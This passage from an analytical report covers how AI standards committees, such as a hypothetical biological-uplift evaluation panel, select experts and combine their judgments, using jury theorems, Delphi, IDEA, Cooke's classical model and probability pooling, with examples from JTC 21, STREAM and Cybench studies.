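All these figures depend on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. Specialists on the same subject often do not, because they have read the same papers and trained in the same methods. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, consider the independence assumption the real weakness of Condorcet's theorem. The theorem can cope with some incompetent voters, a common objection from critics, as long as the average member is better than chance. Common causes of error, such as shared evidence, shared theories and even the temperature of the room, are harder to deal with.

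Suppose that half the time all three specialists on a premise share one judgment, perhaps because they rely on the same laboratory study of beginners. At r = 0.9, a trio is right 97.2% of the time when its members' errors are independent and 90% of the time when they share one judgment, for an average of 93.6%. The chance of getting all three premises right falls from 92% to about 82%.

That is still better than the 73% from nine independent generalists, but the generalists may share errors too. If all nine share one judgment half the time, their 73% falls to about 51%. This drop is larger than the specialists' because the larger group gained more from independence. The break-even point for specialists therefore depends on which members share errors with each other.

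| Who shares one judgment half the time | Accuracy specialists need to match nine members at 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.81 |
| Only the specialists in each trio | 0.86 |
| The specialists in each trio, and also the nine generalists | 0.75 |

Specialists from one field probably share more errors than members of a mixed committee do, so the true figure may be closer to 0.86 than to 0.75. A committee can lower the figure by choosing biologists with experience of different laboratories, or by asking for their judgments before they talk to each other.

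Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a weaker form of Condorcet's theorem still holds. Larger groups can be more reliable than smaller ones, but they do not become infallible, because adding people does not improve the evidence they all rely on. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List prove a version of this for numerical estimates. They allow for situations in which the evidence misleads most people, and assume only that these are less likely than situations in which it is helpful to the same degree. The median estimate then gets more accurate as the group grows, up to a limit.

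Adding specialists improves accuracy only up to a limit, which can be quite low. If there is a 10% chance that the evidence on a premise would mislead nearly everyone, even a huge group will judge that premise correctly only about 90% of the time. With three such premises and independent evidence on each, it will get all three right about 73% of the time. At that point, a second laboratory trial with a different task would help more than having another ten biologists read the results of the first.

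### Choosing the premises and the specialists

In the first table above, the committee treated the two conditions as premises, so it would have concluded that the model gives real help. Suppose it had instead voted on whether the model raises success and whether it gives real help. A majority would say yes to the first and no to the second, so the committee would have to infer that the task is *not* a fair substitute, even though two of the three experts think it is. List warns that anyone who controls the choice of premises can steer the result this way.

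The choice of specialists can be just as decisive. When Expert 1 judges whether the model raises success, the conclusion is no if Expert 2 judges the task and yes if Expert 3 does. In larger groups one appointment matters less, but a weak group can still lower the committee's accuracy. If specialists in two trios have an accuracy of 0.9 and those in the third only 0.6, the committee gets all three premises right about 61% of the time, less often than nine generalists with an accuracy of 0.7.

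The list of premises may also be wrong. The example assumes that a model gives real help only by getting novices past a difficult laboratory step. If a model could help just as much by planning the attack or finding suppliers, the committee might judge all three premises correctly and still miss the danger. When any one of several routes is enough, a member has to reject every route to recognise that a model is harmless, so a large committee that votes on the conclusion will tend to raise false alarms rather than miss dangers.

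Some premises depend on value judgments as well as facts. Whether novices succeed more often with the model is a factual question, but whether a rise of 15 points is large enough to worry about depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that philosophers disagree about whether value judgments can be true or false in the sense that jury theorems require. The safest approach is for the committee to use specialist votes to estimate the effect's size and likely consequences, and to decide separately how much risk is too much.

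Experts may also prefer to give a probability instead of a yes or no. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, adapt the premise-based procedure to this case. The group's probability for each premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise, and the group's premise probabilities then limit the probabilities it can give to everything else. Dietrich and List admit that no purely formal test determines what counts as a premise. A committee can choose the questions that seem most basic, but people may disagree about which those are.

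They prove that if the premises have certain logical connections and the group respects unanimous agreement, the group's probability for each premise must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities. This is much better than the yes-or-no case, where similar conditions lead to a dictatorship. However, each person's weight must be the same on every premise, so the committee could not give biologists extra weight on biology alone. The theorem does not apply to logically independent premises, like the three in the uplift example, so the committee can still favour the relevant specialists there.

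Even with good probabilities for the premises, someone has to judge how they depend on one another before the committee can assess the conclusion. With probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90% for the three premises, the probability that all three are true is about 50% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 40% to 70% if they are related. This judgement is easy to forget when each group looks after only one premise.

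### Giving people a reason to answer honestly

Voting on premises can tempt people to misreport their views. In *Collective Wisdom*, List discusses Jon Elster's example of the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which had to decide whether parliament should have two chambers. The moderates wanted to stabilise the regime and thought two chambers would do so. The reactionaries agreed about the effect but did not want stability, while the radicals wanted stability but thought two chambers would undermine it. Each premise therefore had majority support, even though a majority opposed having two chambers.

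The Assembly voted only on the conclusion and rejected a second chamber. If it had voted on the premises, honest votes would have led to two chambers, so both groups of opponents would have had a reason to lie about one premise. An AI company employee on the uplift committee might face a similar temptation. If they sincerely believe that the laboratory task is unrealistic but expect to lose that vote, they could also deny that the model raises novices' success.

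Specialist groups limit the damage that one dishonest person can do, but they make it easier for two people to take control. If all three premises are true and one of the specialists at 0.9 always votes no, the committee's chance of reaching the right conclusion falls from 92% to 77%. If two members of the same three-person group always vote no, it falls to zero. When all nine members vote on every premise at r = 0.7, one member who always votes no reduces the chance from 73% to 52%, and two reduce it to 27%. A committee that relies on small specialist groups should therefore avoid putting two people with the same commercial interest in the same group.

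Whether members have reason to answer honestly depends on what they want from the vote. Terzopoulou and Endriss find that, with the best weights, members who only want the group to be right do best by answering honestly. Members who want to be seen agreeing with the group are also honest if they don't know how others will vote, but otherwise they have a reason to conform. Those who want their own judgments to prevail have no reason to lie if the committee decides who judges what. If they can choose which premises to judge, they can sometimes gain by keeping quiet about one, because this increases their weight on the other. This result assumes that they care about winning on the premises they judge, so it does not cover someone like the French reactionaries, who would accept losing on a premise to win on the conclusion.

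Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a subtler problem that can arise even if everyone wants the truth. A member's vote changes the result only if the others are evenly split. The member might reason that, in that case, half of the others must have had some reason to favor the opposite answer, and then vote against their own judgment. If many members do this, the committee loses the information it wanted from them. Terzopoulou and Endriss avoid the problem by assuming that the weights are exactly right and that each premise is as likely to be true as false. A real committee can't rely on either assumption, so it would do well to ask members explicitly for their own view of the evidence.

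Keeping votes secret until everyone has answered should also help. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof Judgment Aggregation under Partial Information*, show that withholding even a negligible amount of information about other people's judgments can remove the incentive to manipulate a vote on premises. A secret ballot withholds far more, although members who have argued for months may be able to guess each other's votes well enough to risk manipulating the result.

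## How committee members are chosen and who is missing

The voting rules above depend on the committee already having suitable biologists, statisticians and security analysts. Standards bodies rarely pick these specialists individually. Members join through five main routes, which favour different kinds of knowledge.

### Five routes onto a committee

| Route | Example | Whom it brings in | Whom it tends to keep out |
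|---|---|---|---|
| National delegation | SC 42 and JTC 21 | People who know standards procedure and their country's industry | Anyone without the fees, the time or good English |
| Open volunteering | Comments on NIST drafts | Anyone who spots a mistake | People who hear about the draft too late or cannot work unpaid |
| Membership through an employer | Frontier Model Forum, NIST AI Consortium | People with access to advanced models and testing tools | Individuals, and staff whose employers will not sign the agreement |
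| Appointment by a secretariat | Chairs of the EU Code, the TRAINS taskforce | Well-known specialists and officials with security clearance | Less prominent specialists and, for secret work, most foreigners |
| Invitation by authors | A research team consulting specialists on its draft | People who know the exact question | People outside the authors' network |

National delegations supply most of the experts on formal committees. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains that each country has only one member body in ISO, so a government AI safety institute would have to advise that body or get one of its own specialists nominated. Some national bodies make joining fairly easy. ILNAS's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* describes a Luxembourg commission that is open to companies in the country and gives its 23 delegates access to both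 SC 42 and JTC 21, the European committee.

In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC explains that a company with branches in several EU countries can pay to join the standards body in each one. An anonymous expert described seven people from different countries who voiced very similar opinions and all had the same line manager. The person chairing the meeting might mistake one shared judgment for seven independent ones.

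Small organisations struggle even to follow the work. An employee of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job, and a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. According to slides on the trade unions' experience from a CEN and CENELEC seminar (2026), the unions do not have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies that vote.

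Membership lists also include people who do little. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, three of the first four people listed for the working group on foundational standards had offered to contribute and then stopped responding. An officer on another country's AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people on that committee follow the work and at most five write the standards.

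Open volunteering is cheaper. Anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment on a European draft during its public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But the enquiry comes late, so a biologist who objects to the whole definition of uplift would be asking the committee to start again. Commenters may also need to read other standards first. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration calculated that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards mentioned in one consultation would cost over $1,700 to buy (*Role of Standards*, 2024).

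The EU Code process was open to volunteers, but its chairs were appointed. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest. The chairs, who included the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, held workshops with model developers that other participants did not attend. The number who expressed interest is therefore a poor guide to whose knowledge reached the text.

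In the least formal route, authors invite experts themselves. STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, drew on outside experts this way. Inviting experts suits narrow questions, but authors may overlook people who would have told them they were asking the wrong question.

### Who takes part

Two counts of JTC 21's members differ on whether industry has a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of the committee and adding others whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. The Dutch, French and British figures below come from membership lists that the national bodies publish.

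| Committee | People counted | Companies and consultancies | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55% (38% companies, 17% consultancies) | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French AI committee | Not given | Over half | 18% | 4% |
| British AI committee | 89 | Over half | About 20% | 2% |
| Dutch AI committee | 52 | 58% | Not given | Not given |

Corporate Europe Observatory admits that its list of JTC 21 members is incomplete but sees no reason to expect bias. That seems too confident, because consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising their committee work. The European Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, companies and consultancies could make up between 39% and 68% of the committee.

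The European Commission has given two different accounts of JTC 21's makeup. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026, the Commission cited a survey by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The Commission was answering an official inquiry into its oversight of the process, so it had an interest in showing balance. The survey results are on an internal platform, and the Commission gave no response rate.

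Both counts could be roughly right if many consultants described themselves as independent in the survey. Excluding consultancies from the industry category reduces industry's share of the 143 people from 55% to 38%. A consultant may be independent or may be working for a technology company with no office in the country. JTC 21 does not require consultants to name their clients, so we cannot tell from the counts how many are independent.

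*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also reports that the vast majority of stakeholders represent the AI industry and have technical backgrounds. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *Making digital regulation work*, find an imbalance of participation and influence, and worry about the effect of standards on start-ups. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, and Jäck works for an institute linked to the investor General Catalyst, so their interests differ from those of a campaign group.

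Much less information is available on SC 42. Enterprise Singapore gave no breakdown by employer for the more than 250 experts expected at the April 2026 plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory relies on a 2004 study of ISO as a whole, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. That study is too old to be good evidence about an AI committee in 2026.

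All these counts sort people by employer, which is a poor guide to what they know. A committee could balance companies, universities and charities perfectly without including anyone who has taught a beginner to work in a laboratory. The JTC 21 survey also asked about nationality, gender, experience of standards work, and familiarity with the AI Act and fundamental rights. ETUC's description of it mentions no question about skill in statistics or machine learning. Yet Commission officials told the committee's November 2025 plenary that a shortage of technical expertise had largely caused its delays. Gornet and Herman studied the experiences of people writing AI standards and also found a general lack of experts.

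### Developers who help write the tests

The people who know most about advanced models often work for the companies whose models the standard will test. Excluding them would deprive the committee of knowledge it needs. Software tools and coaching can determine whether a model's measured uplift crosses the threshold for concern, and developers' staff are likely to know which tools matter that much. They also know which instructions a testing team could follow. The Commission adds that companies are the main users of the standards, and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would bar AI providers altogether.

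But the same employees may gain from a weak test. They could argue for less elicitation, a harder laboratory task or a higher threshold for concern, and each proposal might sound like a technical judgment. They may also believe what they argue, because someone who has spent years making a model safe may find an alarming result implausible.

Companies also have influence because they bring text they have already written. A former participant from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. Large companies have such policies, but a university biologist probably does not.

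A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on managing AI within an organisation, shows how much the starting text can matter. According to an expert on both committees, US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee edited the text at both committees. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could weigh harm to people against its own lost profit.

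The expert said that nobody had challenged this definition at SC 42. JTC 21 did challenge it, and the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission later concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this purpose. The case suggests that a committee can overlook a problem when few of its members have reason to look for it. It does not prove that companies chose the definition to weaken European law, since SC 42 was writing for organisations worldwide.

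Separating advice from decisions would make sense for an uplift standard. Company specialists could explain how to get the best performance from a model, and outsiders could check their advice by trying it. People with no stake in the result would then set the threshold. Such people are hard to find because academics may have company grants and third-party evaluators may depend on developers for access or income.

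### Balance, disclosure, seats and money

A balance rule limits how much of a committee one interest can occupy. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards developers, has traditionally held that no single interest should make up more than a third of a group writing a safety standard, or a majority of a group writing any other kind. By Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, JTC 21 would exceed both limits if consultants counted as industry, but only the one-third limit if they did not. A balance rule therefore needs a way to classify consultants. It also has to count employees of one company as a single interest, even when they come from several countries.

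The EU has no such limit. Under its rules, standards bodies are expected to encourage participation, and the Commission's request for AI standards requires them to report every six months on how they have done so. These requirements are easier to meet than a quota, but they don't risk leaving a technical group with too few people to write the standard.

Disclosing experts' employers would let outsiders see who has a stake in the text. JTC 21's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and participants agree not to reveal one another's identities or affiliations without consent. The Commission argues that publishing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that these bodies rely on charging for access to fund their work. The need for this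 income is a stronger reason to protect draft text than to keep the experts' employers secret.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman observed that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to approved standards but had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and participant lists (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November, finding no maladministration but encouraging the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

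The published French, British and Dutch lists show that disclosure is feasible. Industry has more than half the seats on all three committees, so disclosure alone does not produce balance. Disclosure may still help members discount an argument from someone with a stake in the outcome.

Another remedy is to give missing groups non-voting seats. EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, the right to take part in standards work without a vote. The trade union slides describe their right to give an opinion as having "limited teeth". Yet the small-business organisation leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. These two organisations seem to gain more influence by doing the work than by issuing opinions. An uplift committee could also give the non-voting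 seats to developers.

The EU funds these groups' work on standards of every kind. On average, it gives the consumer organisation €1.37 million a year, the small-business organisation €1.65 million, the environmental organisation €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The Commission reports that both the funding and the groups' technical participation have grown, though new laws were also giving them more reason to take part. The groups still complain about long procedures, costs and a lack of skills. The evidence suggests that grants help people attend, but it does not show how much they change the resulting standards.

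Karen Yeung and a colleague named Shaw propose taking the most contested subjects away from private committees. The Commission would preside over those standards itself, as "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do this for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. If it took over, officials would face the same shortage of expertise but have more control over whom they asked.

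### Recognising an expert in another field

Even a committee with money and fair rules may invite the wrong people. Statisticians cannot easily judge a biologist's technical claims, and a field's prejudices may distort their choice. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with researchers in AI safety and ethics, finds a bias towards formal, quantitative and technical work. One researcher working between computer science theory and the study of how people use computers struggled to establish credibility. Uplift trials need people who can run experiments on human participants, and a committee that lacks these specialists could overlook them if it shares this bias.

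The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory from interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as growing a virus. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work fluently without being able to do it, and people acquire it by spending a long time among specialists. A biosecurity analyst who has talked to laboratory scientists for years may have interactional expertise, and could help statisticians find good biologists and understand their answers.

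Collins tested the idea on himself in an experiment published in 2006. He had spent decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, and he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions in writing. Nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins.

If specialists could not distinguish an outsider who spoke fluently about physics from a physicist, statisticians are unlikely to distinguish such an outsider from a biologist. A fluent outsider can still serve a committee as a translator, but interviews are an unreliable way to select its laboratory experts. Collins and Evans therefore stress experience. The committee could ask candidates when they last trained beginners, at which steps the beginners failed, and who can confirm it.

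The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a harder case, in which two apparent experts disagree and a layperson has to choose between them. For example, one biologist might think a lack of hands-on skill will stop nearly all novices, while another thinks many will succeed. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to decide whom to trust.

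- Arguments: the committee may be unable to check the biologists' premises, but it can notice whether one of them answers objections and the other avoids them. This favours good debaters, so it is weak evidence.
- Agreement: other biologists' support counts for more if they reached their views separately. Ten former students repeating their teacher's opinion add very little.
- Appraisals by others: degrees, posts and references show what other specialists think of the two. A distinguished virologist may still know little about novices.
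- Interests: a grant from a developer, or a career built on warning about biological attacks, could bias either biologist.
- Track record: the committee can check whether their past predictions came true.

Goldman puts particular weight on track records, because a layperson can sometimes verify a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But attacks are too rare to give an uplift committee a track record to check.

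A committee could compare two biologists' judgment by asking both to predict the result of a harmless pilot. Suppose one expects 10% of novices to finish the task and the other expects 40%. If 5 of 12 novices finish, that result is about 60 times as likely under the second prediction as under the first. The pilot is far too small to measure uplift, but it can distinguish between two confident forecasts. It would show which biologist better understood these novices and this task, though not which better understands a determined attacker.

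## How experts' separate judgments are collected and combined

Once the uplift committee has found its biologists, statisticians and security analysts, it has to ask them questions, such as which details a test report should include or how likely a model is to help someone start an epidemic. It can ask for comments on a draft or for numerical estimates. Either way, someone has to combine many answers into one, and the result depends on the method they use.

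### Comments on a draft

Open consultation, in which drafters publish a text and decide which comments to accept, is good for finding mistakes but a poor way to measure opinion. Commenters are not a representative sample, and the drafters rarely explain how much weight they gave each comment.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted a smaller, invited group on *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Three lead authors each wrote a draft separately, building on a co-author's earlier checklist, and then merged the drafts. They asked 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. This last step catches wording that everyone approves but people apply differently, and other committees could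 easily copy it.

STREAM's 28 criteria cover the threat model, the construction and scoring of the test, capability elicitation, the model's results, human results for comparison, and the developer's conclusions. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The standard covers only reporting, so a report on a bad test can get full marks if readers can tell from it that the test was bad.

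Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all worked on the STREAM standard, compared three developers' reports with it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that at least one report fully met. No report met the other seven, even partly. None gave an example question, a full account of capability elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

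Results for individual benchmarks were worse than these totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus report's best result for any benchmark was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19.

Some of the missing details change what a score means. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required models to pick every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that didn't show in the easier format. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same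 on the others, though the experts had taken the harder version of the VCT.

The three raters sometimes disagreed, even with a detailed scoring guide. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, then all three discussed the differences and voted if they still could not agree. They also invited the companies to object. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison describes what developers were doing in spring 2025 and cannot show whether the standard improves reporting.

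### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without a meeting. It usually works like this:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately, and nobody learns who gave which answer.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them.
4. The experts answer again and may change their minds.
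5. The facilitator stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers stop changing, and reports the median or the share of experts who agree.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior biologist to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to back down without embarrassment. But the summary also shows everyone the median. Suppose five experts first estimate a risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and then at 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%. The median hasn't moved, yet the group now looks much more certain. The narrower range is an improvement only if somebody's argument persuaded the others. A facilitator can check by asking everyone who changes their estimate to explain why.

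Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues used the method to write GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural scientists who use language models in their research, published in July 2026 (*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*). According to LMU Munich's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), a panel of 80 experts took part in two rounds, and every item on the final list received more than two-thirds of the votes. Ten of the panel members formed a core team that wrote the first draft and revised it using comments from both rounds (GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel*).

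The checklist has 14 core items, including the exact model version, its settings, the prompts, and whether people checked the model's output. Much of this would be just as useful in a report on a capability evaluation. One of the eight optional items is the risk that the model saw relevant material in training. An evaluation committee would probably make this item compulsory, since a model that has memorised the answers can score well without having the ability being tested.

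A two-thirds vote is also weaker than consensus as standards bodies use the word. If all 80 experts voted, as many as 26 could have opposed an item that passed. That matters little for a voluntary checklist, but a formal committee would have to find out whether the 26 had a serious objection.

### The IDEA protocol

Experts can accept or reject a checklist item, but they need a more careful procedure to estimate a probability. One such procedure is IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a modified form of Delphi. Each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the estimates, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically. The experts do not have to agree. The discussion is meant to help them clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and think harder.

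Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the two bounds. The facilitator can then adjust everyone's range to the same level of confidence. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10%, and they are 60% confident that the truth lies between 5% and 20%. A common rule for getting a 90% range is to multiply each bound's distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 2.5% to 25%. This correction is rough, but it keeps the facilitator from treating ranges given with different levels of confidence as equivalent.

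Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried IDEA on a cybersecurity question. They showed experts five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in order of difficulty. For each task, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware if that task were the hardest its language model could solve. Professional forecasters had put the chance without a model at 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

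These figures come from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two participants who had misunderstood what was being asked. Participants had only 15 minutes per task. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which may have cleared up another misunderstanding.

The participants worked in two groups and came to different conclusions. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard exercises. Group B thought that the exercises were tidy puzzles and that real malware development is much messier. On the fourth task, three members of Group A started at 55%, 40% and 60% and ended at 60%, 55% and 60%. A committee that heard only from Group A might have concluded that experts strongly agreed, but Group B was settling on lower numbers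 with the same materials.

Reporting both groups' numbers and the reason they differ would be more useful than averaging them, because the average fits neither argument. The groups disagree about whether hacking exercises resemble real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that more exercises of this kind won't settle the disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

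### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert's judgment equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, from his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the experts don't know the answers but the facilitator does or soon will. A study typically uses about ten.

For each seed question, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. If p stands for these expected shares, s for the shares that actually occur, and N for the number of questions, the facilitator calculates

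2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With ten questions, and misses split about evenly between high and low, the scores look like this.

| True answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
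|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |

An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies calibration by an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. Calibration usually has the larger effect on an expert's weight. If the three experts in the table had equally narrow ranges, the first would get more than 300 times the weight of the third. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, although they may still help the group by explaining their reasoning.

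The main evidence for the method comes from checking how well the weighted combination predicts the answers to the seed questions. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them, but the result is less impressive because the same questions had been used to set the weights.

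Robert Clemen had raised this problem in his *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He left out one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to performance weights would happen about 21% of the time. Cooke objected that the test was biased against performance weights, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that question.

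Colson and Cooke held out about a fifth of the seed questions instead of just one. Performance weights then did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. Their calibration score on the held-out questions was about 75% of the equal-weight score, but they were about twice as informative, so their advantage came from narrower ranges. Narrower ranges are worth the poorer calibration in many engineering problems, but a committee that mainly fears being surprised might prefer the wider ranges of equal weighting.

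No reanalysis can show how well the weights work on the questions a study was meant to answer, because even the held-out questions are seed questions and the answers to the study's main questions seldom become known. An uplift committee could take seed questions from past laboratory trials but hardly any from real attacks. A biologist might therefore earn a high weight on laboratory questions, and the committee would then apply that weight to the biologist's judgment of terrorists' intentions.

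### Three estimates and several answers

Suppose three experts put the probability of some harm at 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, known as a linear pool:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where the weights add up to 1. Another option is to average the log-odds:

log(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + w₂ log(p₂/(1 − p₂)) + w₃ log(p₃/(1 − p₃))

| Rule | Combined probability |
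|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.17 |
| Median | 0.10 |
| Average of log-odds, equal weights | 0.10 |
| Weighted average, weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average, weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.27 |

If the standard calls for action at 0.15, the rule for combining the estimates determines whether action is required. The committee should therefore choose the rule before it sees the estimates, or people will argue for whichever rule gives the result they want.

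The choice should depend partly on why the experts disagree. If the third expert misread the question, no formula will help, and the committee should ask again. If all three have read the same studies and judge them differently, a value near the middle is reasonable. But suppose two experts start from an even chance and move to 0.10, each because of evidence independent of the other's. The odds are 1 to 9 on each body of evidence and 1 to 81 on both together, a probability of about 0.01. Either formula would give 0.10, which is far too high.

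The committee also has to decide how much influence an extreme answer should have. If the first expert says 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the plain average barely changes, from 0.173 to 0.167, but the log-odds average falls from 0.10 to 0.02. Under the log-odds rule, one very confident sceptic can therefore nearly cancel a warning, and an answer of exactly zero makes the combined probability zero. An alarmist can raise the plain average more easily, because the expert who says 0.40 contributes more than three-quarters of the total.

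When a committee takes a plain average, its estimate also depends on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a pilot produces a result that everyone agrees is three times as likely if the harm is real. The committee gets 0.32 if the experts update their own estimates before it averages them, and 0.39 if it averages first and then updates. The log-odds rule gives 0.26 in either order, so a committee that expects to revise its estimate often might reasonably prefer it. But the plain average stays consistent when a committee adds up the probabilities of separate routes to the same harm, so a committee with many routes to add up might prefer the average.

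A committee should use unequal weights only if it could justify them in public. In the table, reversing the weights more than triples the answer. Outsiders can check weights that come from seed questions, but equal weights are safer than weights based on the chair's opinion of the experts.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of risk

After the malware pilot, SaferAI, the non-profit where most of the pilot's authors work, developed a fuller procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimate these quantities without AI, then estimate most of the quantities again at about five levels of AI ability. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its plausible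 range and calculates the total damage, producing a distribution of yearly damage.

The new procedure also fixes some of the pilot's problems. Participants in the pilot were unsure whether a model that could solve a task would do so once or reliably, so the new procedure specifies that it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Experts get background facts and practice questions, and skilled forecasters challenge their reasoning. These steps make the procedure labor-intensive, and one risk model takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question.

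To save time, Murray and colleagues also tried a language model in place of the experts. They gave it five detailed roles, such as an experienced tester of company defences, and averaged the five answers. Its estimates tracked the difficulty of the tasks and agreed closely with one of two human groups, but this agreement is weak support because the humans disagreed with each other. The five answers are also likely to share the same mistakes because they came from one model. The method may be useful for identifying which quantities matter most before asking real experts about them.

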